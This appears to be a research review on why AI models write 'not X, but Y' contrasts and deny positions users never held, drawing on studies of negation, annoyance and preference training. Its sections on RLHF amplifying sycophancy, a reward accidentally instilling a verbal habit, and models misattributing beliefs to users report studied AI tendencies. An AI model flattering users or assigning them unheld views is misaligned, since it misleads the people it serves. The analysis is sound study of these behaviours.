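A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Peng and colleagues call their values moderate, which conventionally means 0.41 to 0.60, but they report a κ of 0.077 for the main categories, which is close to chance. If the annotators used the three categories about as often as Claude did, chance agreement would be 49%, and 77 matches would give a κ of about 0.55. For a κ of 0.077, both would have had to put around 85% of the cases in a single category. The printed value is therefore probably an error, and the raw agreement is safer to use until someone corrects it.

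Even on the favorable reading, trained annotators disagreed about the main category in 23% of cases. Peng and colleagues add that unlicensed and redundant uses are particularly hard to tell apart. Their combined share, 52%, is therefore somewhat more reliable than the 24% for unlicensed uses alone.

### What this means for misattribution

These results give little support to the literal complaint that assistants put words in people's mouths. Explicit misattribution, where the text assigns somebody a position they don't hold, made up less than 1% of the sample. An unlicensed denial doesn't explicitly assign anyone a position and leaves the user to infer any belief. Check 2 isn't designed to catch that inference, so these cases go to check 5.

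The 74 unlicensed uses may also count as misattributions, depending on which view of negation one accepts. On the weak view, these uses are irrelevant but don't imply that anybody believed X, so the number of misattributions stays at two.

On the blunt version of the strong view, all 74 would imply a mistaken belief without any grounds, which raises the total to 76, or a quarter of the sample. By the same standard, the 86 redundant uses would count too, because they repeat a correction the reader has already received as if they still hadn't accepted it. So would some substantive uses, like the swimmer's, that reject an idea nobody held. More than half of all uses would then be false accusations, including some that work perfectly well, so this is probably the wrong thing to count.

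The milder version would move the number the other way, because it lets a general expectation support a denial. Some of the 74 may reject ideas that are common enough to qualify, and the football fan's defense of the Messi commentary would then succeed. Someone would have to go through the 74 again and check how common each rejected idea is to know how many qualify.

The search required both halves of "not X, but Y", so the sample also leaves out reassurances such as "You're not lazy", where misattribution is most plausible. Each prompt was a single message from a benchmark, and many asked for an essay, a solution or an explanation. Two misattributions in 307 is good evidence about how models write on such tasks, but weak evidence about how they talk to somebody who is upset.

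### Straw men in research papers

In a related study of English research papers, Zamaraeva and colleagues checked whether the alternative an author rejects with "rather than" is a straw man, which they define as "something no competent author in the field would seriously adopt or defend". Their instructions to coders list three typical kinds: an absolute claim ("guaranteeing correct output on every input"), an error or cheat ("tuning hyperparameters on the test set") and a naive simplification ("picking answers at random"). An existing method or a common default is not a straw man, since a reader might well assume the authors had used it.

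This test differs from Peng and colleagues' check for a cue because a straw man depends on what people in a field believe, whereas licensing depends on what has come up in the conversation. A processor is a reasonable suspect when a computer is slow, so denying that it is the bottleneck doesn't attack a straw man, even if nothing in the conversation has raised it. Conversely, if a student writes that they tuned their model on the test set, a teacher has good reason to reject the practice, although no competent researcher would defend it.

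Four people coded the same 151 uses and found 42, 40, 12 and 7 straw men. Agreement between pairs of coders (κ) ranged from 0.10 to 0.27. GPT-6 models given only the definition did no better, reaching a κ of 0.14 to 0.17 with one of the coders. The coders agreed mostly on a few clear cases, such as "this is counted rather than assumed". The definition depends on what a competent author would never do, and people have very different ideas of what that is.

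Despite the disagreement, the codes were somewhat related to readers' reactions. Two of the researchers had separately marked which uses annoyed them. The two coders who never judged annoyance gave the straw-man label, on average, to 34% of the uses that annoyed the first researcher and 18% of those that researcher found legitimate. For the second researcher, the figures were 55% and 19%, but the 55% is based on only ten uses.

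There are reasons for caution about the link between straw men and annoyance. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions for marking annoyance may have drawn attention to straw men, because they included the invented example "accurate, reliable results rather than inaccurate, unreliable ones". They also chose the uses for coding partly because one reader had found them annoying. The proportions therefore show only that straw men and annoyance tend to go together, not how common straw men are in research papers.

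A paper can also contain a straw man without wrongly attributing a view to the reader. "Counted rather than assumed" rejects a mistake the writers themselves might have made. Other cases seem aimed at rival researchers. A conversation between one user and one assistant has fewer people who could hold the rejected view, so results from papers may not apply there.

### Do assistants misjudge what users believe?

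Neither study covers English conversations with assistants, where most of the complaints come from. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have checked the denials in such conversations against what the users believed. To do that, researchers would need to collect real exchanges, find the denials, and ask each user whether they had believed the denied claim and whether the reply made them think the assistant assumed they had.

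Several recent studies examine related errors. The closest is *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025), in which models annotated the beliefs of a person searching a building and the person guiding them. Its error analysis includes a category for unsupported beliefs. When a speaker said only "yes", a Gemma model recorded a belief that the searcher knew where a platform and a cubicle were. The reference annotation contained no such belief. *Born Pragmatic, Trained to Hallucinate?*, by Li, Tian and colleagues, describes a more general tendency to read too much into contexts that call for a literal reading. All nine models tested were less accurate in those contexts than in ones that called for an implied meaning. Models can therefore attribute more to a speaker than the speaker expressed, but neither study tested models that were advising the person they misread.

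In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the person behind a message and give a probability for each description. For a user who asked whether they were wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o gave a 30% probability to the description of someone who "knows they may be in the wrong" and wants reassurance. Across the prompts about personal conflicts and advice, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions.

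These assumptions weren't necessarily wrong. Annotators picked the best of three GPT-4o descriptions and rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average, although they were judging strangers' messages. There is clearer evidence of a mismatch in what people expect of an AI. Cheng and colleagues wrote messages that asked indirectly for reassurance and showed them to two groups. In one group, 94% thought that someone sending such a message to another person wanted comfort or encouragement. In the other group, who imagined sending it to an AI, only 58% expected that kind of support. An assistant that responds as a friend would may therefore say "You're not broken" to someone who wanted information. The assistant would have misjudged what the user wants, but the user could feel that it had misjudged what they believe about themselves.

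*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) suggests that such mistakes can persist. When a request is incomplete, models tend to make an early assumption about what the user means and keep it. They may even mistake a correction in the user's next message for confirmation. The paper is again about intentions rather than positions, but a user who never blamed their willpower could have similar trouble getting an assistant to drop the subject.

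Models also make the opposite mistake and fail to recognize beliefs that users do hold. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested ten open-weight models with prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower when X was false. In many of their written-out chains of reasoning, the models checked whether X was true. Across "believe" and three similar expressions, the models answered correctly 48% of the time when X was false. Telling the models not to check the facts raised this to 81%, and telling them to check lowered it to 37%.

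The instruction shows that the models could identify the user's belief but often judged the claim instead. The same confusion might contribute to unprompted denials. A model that evaluates whether running depends on willpower, without tracking whether the user thinks so, could deny the claim whether or not the user believes it. Nguyen and Salim didn't test this, and they used only open-weight models, so commercial assistants may behave differently.

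Finally, assistants overlook many misconceptions that do need correcting. *XYBench* (2026) measures how well models respond to requests that rest on a misconception. Even when told to correct any misconceptions, models identified fewer than people did, by up to 22 percentage points on one set of questions. The instruction helped models notice more misconceptions but changed their solutions much less. An assistant can therefore miss the mistaken idea that prompted a question while rebutting one the user never had.

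## What an unprompted denial does to the reader

When an assistant tells a user who never blamed their willpower that morning running isn't about willpower, the user might later remember willpower as part of the advice. They might also conclude that the assistant thinks they blamed it, or find the sentence annoying and trust the rest of the answer less. The evidence on memory and inference comes mostly from experiments with stories, interviews and headlines, and the evidence on annoyance comes from research papers, so applying any of it to chatbots requires extrapolation.

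### Remembering the rejected alternative

Zamaraeva and colleagues cite Gonzales (2026) for the concern that overusing negation could harm how readers process information. The simplest version is that naming an idea puts it in the reader's mind, even if the sentence denies it.

*Effects of Negation and Situational Presence on the Accessibility of Text Information* (Kaup and Zwaan, 2003) measured how available a word is to readers just after a denial. Students read short stories that each mentioned one color. After the sentence with the color, they saw a word such as "pink" and pressed a key to say whether it had appeared in the story. One group of 48 saw the word after half a second, and another 48 after a second and a half. Faster responses suggest the word was more available.

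| Sentence | Response after 0.5 s | Response after 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| "Sam was relieved that Laura was wearing her pink dress." | 727 ms | 770 ms |
| "Sam wished that Laura was not wearing her pink dress." | 776 ms | 787 ms |
| "Sam wished that Laura was wearing her pink dress." | 751 ms | 807 ms |
| "Sam was relieved that Laura was not wearing her pink dress." | 763 ms | 827 ms |

After half a second, people responded about 30 ms more slowly if the color had come after "not". After a second and a half, "not" made no reliable difference, but people responded about 40 ms more slowly if Laura wasn't wearing the dress. A combined analysis of the two groups found no reliable interaction with the delay, so it is less certain that the pattern changed over time. "Not" didn't make the color more available at either delay, which counts against the simplest version of the concern.

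Kaup and Zwaan compared denying something with asserting it, but the alternative to an unprompted denial is not mentioning the idea at all. Giora (2007) reviews experiments that come closer to this comparison. After an isolated sentence such as "The door is not open", the concept "open" is active at first, but falls to its baseline level or below within about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. So a denied idea seems to fade in the very short term.

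People can correctly deny that something was present and still misremember it minutes later as having been there. "I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent" (Mayo, Schul and Burnstein, 2004) describes a study by Fiedler and colleagues in which people watched a video of an apartment and then answered questions about objects in it, some of which, such as a hat rack, weren't there. They correctly said these objects were absent, but twenty minutes later they mistakenly recognized them more often than absent objects nobody had asked about. The hat rack is similar to a position that an assistant denies unprompted, since people thought of it only because someone else mentioned it.

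Mayo and colleagues tested two accounts of how people store a denial. In the first, a reader turns "not guilty" into "innocent" and stores that. In the second, the reader stores "guilty" with a separate marker meaning "not", which can later get lost. The researchers suspected that people do the first when an opposite comes readily to mind and the second when it doesn't.

To find suitable words, the researchers asked Hebrew speakers to name opposites. More than 80% gave "tidy" and "messy" as opposites of each other. For "responsible" or "romantic", more than 80% could think of no opposite or just put "not" in front of the word. In the main experiment, 224 students read descriptions such as "Tom is not a tidy person" and judged whether various behaviors fitted them. After five minutes of word puzzles, the students took an unexpected test. They saw each person's name with one behavior that fitted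 the description and one that didn't, and had to write down the original description.

People lost the "not" in 38% of cases when the negated word had no ready opposite, so that someone who was "not responsible" became "responsible", compared with 14% when it had one. In 13% of cases, they kept the meaning but replaced a phrase such as "not warm" with a word such as "cold". They added a "not" to a plain description such as "responsible" in only 6% of cases.

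These figures understate the difference for ordinary sentences, because half the students saw denials marked by a red background instead of the word "not". Among those who read "not", the loss was 45% without a ready opposite and 10% with one.

The experiments don't show that "not X but Y" leaves people remembering X, because neither gave readers a Y. When Laura wasn't wearing her pink dress, Kaup and Zwaan's readers never learned what color she was wearing instead, and Mayo and colleagues' readers learned only what Tom was not. A chatbot usually does give a replacement, as in "morning running isn't about willpower, it's about habit". "Willpower" has no obvious opposite, so the denial alone looks like the fragile kind. But if an opposite that readers supply for themselves protects the meaning, a replacement that the writer supplies might do so too.

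Following a denial with the correct claim may not stop readers from misremembering what was denied. A reader told that running regularly takes habit, not willpower, could easily remember that the advice involved both, because the two aren't opposites. In *When Debunking Scientific Myths Fails (and When It Does Not)*, Peter and Koch studied news reports that present a common myth and refute it with scientific facts. Readers tended to misremember myths as true after a few minutes, and the effect was stronger after five days, even though the reports had given them the facts. The effect may differ in size for one line about running, which is easier to remember than a news report on several myths.

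Reassurances such as "You're not broken" often include no alternative description, which makes the original experiments more relevant to them. The choice of word could matter here too. Mayo and colleagues' participants readily found an opposite for "lazy" ("industrious"), so people should usually remember "You're not lazy" correctly. The experiment didn't include "broken", and no one in it read a description of themselves, which people may remember differently.

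### Concluding that someone believes it

A reader can remember a denial perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The best evidence on how this happens comes from research on leading questions, which resemble unprompted denials because the speaker appears to have a reason for raising the subject.

Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, recorded interviews in which one student questioned another. Some questions implied that the person answering was outgoing ("What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?"), and others implied that she was shy. The researchers played the tapes to male students and asked them to rate the woman who had been questioned on a scale from 1 (introverted) to 7 (extroverted). Some listeners heard only the questions.

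Those listeners never heard her speak, but they rated her 4.98 after the outgoing questions and 3.77 after the shy ones. Students who had read only background information rated her 4.40. The listeners drew conclusions about her even though they recognized that the questions were biased and said that her answers would reveal more about the questions than about her. Swann and colleagues explain this with Grice's maxims. People expect speakers to have evidence for what they say, so the listeners assumed that the interviewer knew something about her.

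A second experiment tested this explanation. When the researchers told listeners that the interviewer had drawn the questions from a fishbowl, those who heard only the questions stopped using them as evidence about the person being interviewed. Their inference had depended on believing that the interviewer chose the questions for that person.

"It's not about willpower" could invite the same inference about the user. Like the listeners who knew about the fishbowl, a reader who has noticed that the assistant writes such sentences to everyone should not draw that inference.

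The comparison is imperfect because "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" is about the behavior of the person being asked, while "Morning running isn't about willpower" is about running. "You're not lazy" is closer, since it is also about the person addressed. The listeners were also onlookers, whereas a user is addressed directly and knows what they believe, so an unprompted denial can mislead them only about what the assistant thinks.

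Gruenfeld and Wyer reported in 1992 that a denial in a newspaper can also make readers more inclined to believe the thing it denies. Wagner-Egger and Gygax followed this up in *Diana Was Not Involved in the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks!* (2018). Participants rated the plausibility of 24 statements, eight of them related to conspiracy theories, first without a source and then as statements from a serious or a free newspaper. The changes in ratings depended on how informative the statements were, and the researchers discuss them as a "boomerang effect", in which opinion moves away from what the headline asserts.

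Hardly anyone suspects Princess Diana of involvement in the 9/11 attacks, so a headline denying it tells readers nothing new. Because newspapers are supposed to print news, readers may wonder whether there was something to deny, and the denial can boomerang. Participants still found the official versions of events more plausible than the conspiracy theories overall, so a denial can boomerang without persuading anyone of the theory.

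Kapferer, writing about rumors and official denials, summarizes research on innuendo, including a 1981 study by Wegner and colleagues. Innuendo was less persuasive than a direct accusation but still left a negative impression, even when its source had little credibility. Readers who distrust a chatbot might therefore still be partly influenced by what it hints at. But innuendo about a public figure gives readers new information about a stranger, whereas users already know a good deal about themselves.

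### An experiment with users

No experiment found so far tests whether users feel that an assistant has attributed a belief to them. There also seems to be no study of how people react when an assistant misstates their position outright, which would be a useful comparison. The leading-question experiments suggest how researchers could study both questions.

They could recruit people who want to start running in the mornings and ask them privately what is stopping them. The participants would then put the plain question, "How do I start running in the mornings?", to an assistant and receive one of four answers at random. All four would give the same advice about shoes, and only the opening would vary:

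- "Morning running is about habit."
- "Morning running isn't about willpower, it's about habit."
- "Many people think morning running is about willpower, but it's about habit."
- "You think morning running is about willpower, but it's about habit."

Participants would first describe in their own words what the assistant seems to think about them, before any question mentions willpower and puts the idea in their heads. They would then estimate how likely it is that the assistant thinks they blame willpower, and say whether it had misrepresented them. As in the fishbowl experiment, half of them would learn beforehand that the assistant opens many of its answers this way, whatever the user has written.

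The main comparison is between the first two answers, the plain one and the one with the denial, among people who don't blame willpower. If the denial makes them more likely to say the assistant thinks they blame willpower, that supports the complaint about misattribution. If they respond to both answers in the same way, the denial is only padding. The fourth answer shows how people respond on the same measures when the misattribution is unmistakable. If 10% of people who don't blame willpower felt misrepresented by the plain answer and 20% by the denial, researchers would need about 200 of them for each answer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

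### Annoyance

The evidence on annoyance is more direct, although the passages studied came from research papers. Two of the researchers in Zamaraeva and colleagues' study read 1,000 uses of "rather than", along with the sentences before and after each, and marked those that annoyed them for any reason. They didn't know which paper a use came from or when it was written. Of the uses from 2026, 11.5% annoyed the first researcher and 8.3% the second. Of those from 2019, 1.6% annoyed the first and none annoyed the second.

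The two researchers were mostly annoyed by different uses. The first marked 91 and the second marked 66, but only 19 were the same, compared with about six if they had picked at random. A difference in tolerance doesn't explain this, because nearly all of the second researcher's 66 should then have annoyed the first as well. Inconsistency doesn't explain it either. When the researchers unknowingly saw some uses again, they gave the same label as before about 80% of the time.

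A small chance of annoyance adds up over a paper. If each use annoys a reader with probability $p$, the reader gets past one use without annoyance with probability $1-p$. If the uses are independent, they get past $k$ uses with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one annoying use is:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The median paper from 2026 contains six uses, so the first researcher ($p = 0.115$) has a 52% chance of meeting at least one annoying use, and the second ($p = 0.083$) has a 41% chance. Zamaraeva and colleagues did the calculation across all the papers, which contain anywhere from no uses to more than 35, and got 51% and 42%. For papers from 2019, the first researcher's chance was about 1%.

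The formula could be inaccurate if writers who use the construction often also use it more carefully. They don't appear to, since each researcher found 12% of the uses annoying in the papers that had the most. But the uses that annoyed the second researcher were concentrated in certain papers, while the formula assumes they are independent, so 42% is somewhat too high. Both figures also describe readers who look closely at every use, because the software highlighted each one. Someone reading normally would pass over many of them. The two researchers also expected the newer uses to annoy them more, although they couldn't see which uses were newer.

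#### What the annoying uses have in common

Annoying uses tended to praise one alternative and disparage the other, as in "meaningful signals rather than artifacts". A GPT-6 model rated how favorably the writer presented each alternative, from −2 to +2, without seeing the annoyance labels. In the uses that annoyed the first researcher, the asserted alternative scored 2.21 points higher than the rejected one. In the uses that researcher found legitimate, the gap was 0.86 points. For the second researcher, the gaps were 1.62 and 0.94.

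Part of this difference comes from writers who speak well of what they reject. One paper called its design "intentionally diagnostic rather than a complete simulation of deployment", implying that a complete simulation would have been better. Writers favored the rejected alternative in this way in about a fifth of the legitimate uses, but in few of the annoying ones. When Zamaraeva and colleagues left these cases out, the gap was still larger for annoying uses, but by less (2.41 against 1.89 for the first researcher).

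Disavowals also annoyed people, even though they needn't disparage anything. In a disavowal, the writer declines a stronger description of their own claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In a separate set of about 400 uses from real papers and papers written by GPT models, the first researcher found 52% of disavowals annoying, compared with 9% of other uses. The second researcher found 21% of disavowals and 5% of other uses annoying. None of the uses from 2019 were disavowals, compared with 11% of those from 2026.

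Zamaraeva and colleagues use disavowal to explain why revising a paper can make it more annoying. When Claude models revised papers they had written, the share of uses that annoyed the first researcher rose from 10% to 23%, and disavowals became about twice as common. But accounting for disavowals reduced the estimated effect of revision by only about a third. The rest of the effect could be due to chance, since there were only 160 uses and one reader, or to something else that changed in revision.

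A disavowal, like "counted rather than assumed", rejects something the *writer* might have said or done, and it can tell readers something they need to know about the evidence. People can therefore intensely dislike a contrast without feeling that it misrepresents them. The same dislike may partly explain complaints about chatbots' denials, even when users say they object to being assigned views they never expressed.

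#### Whether readers are reacting to AI

Annoyance might also be a reaction to anything that seems to come from a language model. To check this, the same two researchers guessed whether other passages from the papers were written by a person or a model. The first researcher's annoyance was unrelated to these guesses (a correlation of −0.01 across 125 papers), and the second's was weakly related (0.18). Suspicion of AI may contribute to some people's annoyance, but it can't fully explain it.

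But the construction does arouse suspicion. Two other readers, who had never judged annoyance, guessed whether a person or a language model had written passages with and without "rather than". Among passages from 2019 papers, one reader thought 41% of those with the phrase were probably by a language model, compared with 21% of those without it. The other reader's figures were 24% and 11%. Neither could reliably tell passages by GPT models from passages published in 2019. A human writer who uses the construction now risks looking like a chatbot, even if they have always written that way. Zamaraeva and colleagues didn't ask whether suspicious readers trusted the papers less.

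It is also unclear how well these results apply to conversations. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that a contrast can seem careful in a conversation but look like advocacy in a scientific argument. If so, users might tolerate more contrasts than reviewers do. But a user who consults an assistant every day will see far more than six. The same method would work on chat logs if users marked the denials that annoyed them in their own conversations.

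## Explanations for why assistants do it

Developers train assistants to give answers that people like, yet assistants write many sentences that people complain about. Oremus reports that nobody seems to know the cause for certain, perhaps not even the companies that build the models. Proposed causes include the people and models that rate answers and the text that models learn from. A few explanations involve training for a different purpose, such as making assistants honest or good at mathematics.

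### Raters like how the contrast sounds

"Morning running isn't about willpower, it's about habit" can sound more insightful than "Morning running is about habit" because it suggests that the writer considered the obvious answer and found a better one. Chakrabarty told Oremus that reviewers might have rewarded this appearance of insight. A rater can get that impression without checking whether anybody had proposed the obvious answer.

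In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) argues that raters prefer answers that sound confident and committed, and calls preference training "probably the decisive" source of the habit. Epanorthosis is the classical name for a figure of speech in which speakers correct what they have just said, often by replacing it with something stronger. One of Boggia's examples is "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation."

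Boggia's account best fits contrasts that make a claim bigger. Zamaraeva and colleagues' account, in which a contrast seems careful or honest, best fits disavowals, which make a claim smaller. Both could be right about different sentences. Together, though, they could explain almost any contrast after the fact, so a fair test has to look at each kind of contrast separately.

Boggia's argument that preference training encourages these rebuttals rests partly on work by Juzek and Ward on why chatbots overuse words such as "delve". They found no evidence that the models' architecture, method of picking words or original training text was responsible. Their comparison of models was consistent with a role for preference training, but they left the question open. Boggia reasons that if preference training can make models overuse a word, it can also make them overuse a construction, but acknowledges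 that this is an inference.

In one case, a developer did trace a habit to a reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to use goblins and gremlins frequently in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI found that two thirds of the mentions came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of all answers. When OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures, those with creatures tended to be scored higher by the reward for a nerdy style in 76% of the datasets.

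The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI hadn't meant to reward these mentions, so the case shows that a reward can create a verbal habit by accident. No developer appears to have published a similar investigation of contrasts.

If raters' preferences are the cause, the habit should grow most when a developer trains on preference data that strongly favors the contrast.

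This explanation's predictions about context depend on what raters like about denials. If they like how denials sound, they should favor them even when nothing in the conversation called for one. But raters may favor only helpful corrections, and a reward model trained on their ratings could still learn to reward corrections in general. In that case, people would prefer denials that the conversation called for over those it didn't, while the reward model would score both kinds highly.

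### How a slight preference can grow

Raters would need only a slight preference for the contrast. In HelpSteer3, the larger of the two human-rated datasets, Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that including "rather than" multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.24. Between two otherwise equal answers, the one with the phrase would win about 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward difference of $d = \ln 1.24 \approx 0.215$.

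Under the formula from Rafailov and colleagues, ideal training multiplies the odds of the contrast by $e^{d/\beta}$, where β is the strength of the penalty on drift. Suppose again that only two answers are possible, and that a share $p$ of the assistant's answers contained the contrast before training. The share afterwards, $q$, satisfies:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{d/\beta}$$

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) writes the same result in logarithms, where training simply adds $d/\beta$ to the log-odds. The weaker the penalty, the more a fixed preference grows. For an assistant that starts with the contrast in 5% of its answers, the formula gives:

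| Strength of the penalty (β) | Odds multiplied by | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 74 | 80% |
| No penalty | no limit | 100% |

The last row follows from a theorem in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). Without a penalty, the ideal assistant always gives the answer with the highest reward, however small its lead.

Repeated training with the same reward can have the same effect as a weak penalty on drift if each round measures drift from the model the last round produced. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in the ideal case, $k$ rounds with a penalty of β are equivalent to one round with a penalty of β/k. At β = 1, one round raises the rate of the habit from 5% to only 6%, but ten rounds raise it to 31%.

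A reward model can also make the contrast more common without any further training, if a developer has the assistant write several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If eight answers are equally good apart from the contrast, and each has a 5% chance of containing it, at least one will contain it 34% of the time. The developer will then keep an answer with the contrast, even if the reward model scores it only slightly higher. In practice answers differ in many other ways, so such a small difference in score would seldom decide which one is kept.

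#### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that answers won because of the contrast. Zamaraeva and colleagues controlled only for length, so answers with "rather than" may have been better in other respects. The calculation also assumes that the reward model learned exactly this preference and that training reached its ideal result. It allows for only two answers, although a real assistant chooses among a vast number.

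Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop the restriction to two answers. Their subject is agreement with users' false beliefs, but their result applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks. It implies:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Here $r$ is an answer's reward, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the assistant's original answers with the feature, and $m_0$ is the same average over those without it. Because the exponential grows quickly, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others.

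Suppose β is 0.1 and every answer with the contrast gets a reward of 0.2. Of the plain answers, 95% get 0 and the other 5%, which are excellent, get 0.6. The answers with the contrast have the higher average reward, 0.2 against 0.03, but training would cut the odds of the contrast by about two thirds, because the assistant would learn to write the excellent plain answers. A small average preference for the contrast therefore doesn't guarantee that training will make it more common.

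The result also depends on how often the model used the form before preference training. With β at 0.1 and the original preference of 0.215, a form that appears in 5% of answers rises to 31%, but one that appears in 0.1% rises only to 0.9%. Preference training does little to spread a sentence that the model hardly ever writes. Even if raters are mainly responsible, something else has to get the model to write the contrast first.

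### The cost of repetition

A reader may enjoy the first contrast but be sick of them by the fiftieth. Zamaraeva and colleagues argue that when people judge one pair of answers at a time, their judgments reflect the enjoyment but not the fatigue.

A reward model's input may include earlier messages from the same conversation, but it doesn't include the assistant's other conversations with that user or anyone else. Rebutting a position the user never held can therefore earn as much reward the hundredth time the user sees it as the first.

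Suppose a reader's first contrast gives 1 unit of pleasure and each later one gives 0.1 less than the one before. The eleventh gives none, and each one after that subtracts from the total, so after 21 the reader is no better off than if they had seen none. A rater who comes fresh to each pair would still prefer the contrast every time, and training on those choices would not teach a model to stop at ten.

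Professional raters read many answers and may tire of the contrast just as users do, but they can vote against it only when one answer in a pair has it and the other doesn't. Once a model uses the contrast in most of its answers, many pairs have it in both, and raters' choices between those answers reveal little about whether they like it. Preference data therefore becomes less useful for correcting the habit as it becomes more common.

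If this argument is right, raters who read many answers in a row from one assistant should like the contrast less than raters who see isolated pairs of answers. Raters can also notice repetition within a single answer, so they should tolerate its fifth contrast less than its first. Preference training should then raise the share of answers that contain a contrast more than the number of contrasts in each.

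### Models learn it from text

#### Advertising and explanation

The web contains a lot of advertising, and Boggia argues that models learned the contrast partly from sales pages and motivational posts. Boggia considers this influence plausible but notes that nobody has measured it. The form suits advertising because it makes an ordinary product sound grander. Oremus recalls a 1990s frozen-pizza slogan, "It's not delivery. It's DiGiorno."

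Boggia used software to count contrasts such as "not X, but Y" and "Not X. Y" in several kinds of human writing. The rates per 10,000 words were 17.2 in argument and 14.9 in speeches, but only 2.4 in journalism and 1.2 in encyclopedia articles. These figures suggest that persuasive writing in general is rich in contrasts, although Boggia had no human advertising to count. They are rough, because the argument and the speeches date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and because most of the contrasts that an Italian version of the software reported in human text were false positives.

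The habit may also come from explanatory writing. People who answer questions online often correct a misconception because the person asking has one. A model could learn that answers tend to contain corrections without learning that the corrections depend on the questions. Boggia's rate for human answers on Stack Exchange was 8.2, well above the rate for journalism.

Imitation alone should make a model use the contrast about as often as the writing it imitates. It could explain a higher rate only if assistants wrote like advertisers even when users asked for something else, or if later training amplified the habit. If imitation is the cause, the habit should be present before the model is trained on example answers or preferences, and it should be strongest in persuasive writing. The user's beliefs should matter less than the kind of text they ask for.

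#### A safe next phrase

Several experts told Oremus that a model can continue "This is" more easily with "not just" than with an apt description. The phrase is safe because it postpones choosing among many descriptions, each fairly unlikely. Once the model has written and rejected the obvious description, the better one is easier to find.

The argument is strongest when the software always picks the most likely continuation. If 30 direct descriptions each have a probability of 3% and "not just" has the remaining 10%, the direct descriptions are together nine times as likely, but this software will write "not just" every time. Software that samples in proportion to the probabilities will write it only 10% of the time.

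Boggia agrees that contrasts are a likely continuation but gives this mechanism a smaller role, because a well-trained model usually picks the right word the first time. In Boggia's view, generation mainly reveals a habit the model acquired in training. Unlike a human writer, a model can't delete a clumsy opening.

If postponement is the cause, the habit should be present before preference training, and it should weaken when the model samples more randomly. The denial should also tend to come first. "It's a matter of habit, not willpower" postpones nothing, because the model has already chosen "habit" when it reaches the denial. The same is true of most uses of "rather than". Oremus doesn't name the experts, and they offered no direct evidence for this account.

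Robbins, in *Metannoying*, also traces the contrast to how models handle words, but explains it differently. Early language software represented a word by the words that appear near it. "Hot" and "cold" appear in very similar sentences ("I like hot coffee", "I like cold coffee"), so the software placed them close together although they are opposites. Robbins proposes that a model writes out both the rejected and the asserted alternative because it can't work out the opposition internally. Naming both also makes the meaning clear to the widest audience, which Robbins calls "an insurance policy on clarity".

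This account predicts that assistants will draw more contrasts between words that are close in meaning and easy to confuse, and fewer contrasts as models get better at representing opposites. Robbins offers no direct evidence that the problem causes the contrasts, and concedes in a footnote that modern models may represent opposites better than the early software did. The account also doesn't easily explain contrasts between words like "willpower" and "habit", which aren't opposites.

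#### Text from other models

Models now learn from one another's writing. Elyas Masrour, an engineer at the AI-detection company Pangram, told Oremus that training on text from other chatbots reinforces the contrast in new models and makes it hard to remove. Oremus also cites a Barron's finding that the construction more than quadrupled in corporate communications between 2023 and 2025, and much of that writing may become training data. Chakrabarty describes a "vicious loop" in which models learn from text full of contrasts and AI raters then favor more of them.

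The goblins are a precedent here too. OpenAI found many answers mentioning goblins and gremlins among the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. By its account, a reward makes the creatures more common in a model's answers, developers reuse some of those answers as examples, and the next model learns the habit by imitating them.

This explanation accounts well for why the habit persists and why it appears in assistants from competing companies, but it doesn't explain where the first model got it. It predicts that newer models will use the contrast more than older ones, and that a model fine-tuned on answers from a model that uses the contrast often will inherit the habit even if no one rates the new model's answers. The flaws should carry over too, so a model trained on many denials of positions users never held should also write such denials.

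### Training with other aims

#### Looking honest

Developers want assistants to admit what they don't know. The judge that rated answers for UltraFeedback scored honesty as one of four aspects, and under the dataset's definition, models should "express uncertainty towards the given problem". A well-calibrated assistant is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Calibration is hard to achieve, and a judge can't check it from one answer. A disavowal is much easier, because the assistant only has to name a stronger claim and decline to make it, and a judge can quickly see that it has done so.

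Zamaraeva and colleagues propose this explanation for the rise of "rather than" in research papers. Their evidence, which they describe as indirect, includes an experiment in which instructions to be honest changed how often models used several kinds of contrast. If the explanation is right, evaluators who score honesty should favor disavowals more than evaluators who score helpfulness, and models should use disavowals most where claims are uncertain. If a developer suppresses one phrase, models should use another for the same purpose. The explanation does little to account for "it's not about willpower", which doesn't weaken any claim, or for "You're not broken".

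#### Avoiding flattery

Preference training can also make an assistant too agreeable, because raters often like answers that share their views. One remedy is to penalize agreement. Shapira and colleagues show that a penalty of this kind is the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from making an assistant more likely to endorse users' false beliefs. Under such a penalty, an answer with "it's not X" can score higher than one that accepts X, and an assistant might learn that contradicting people is good in general.

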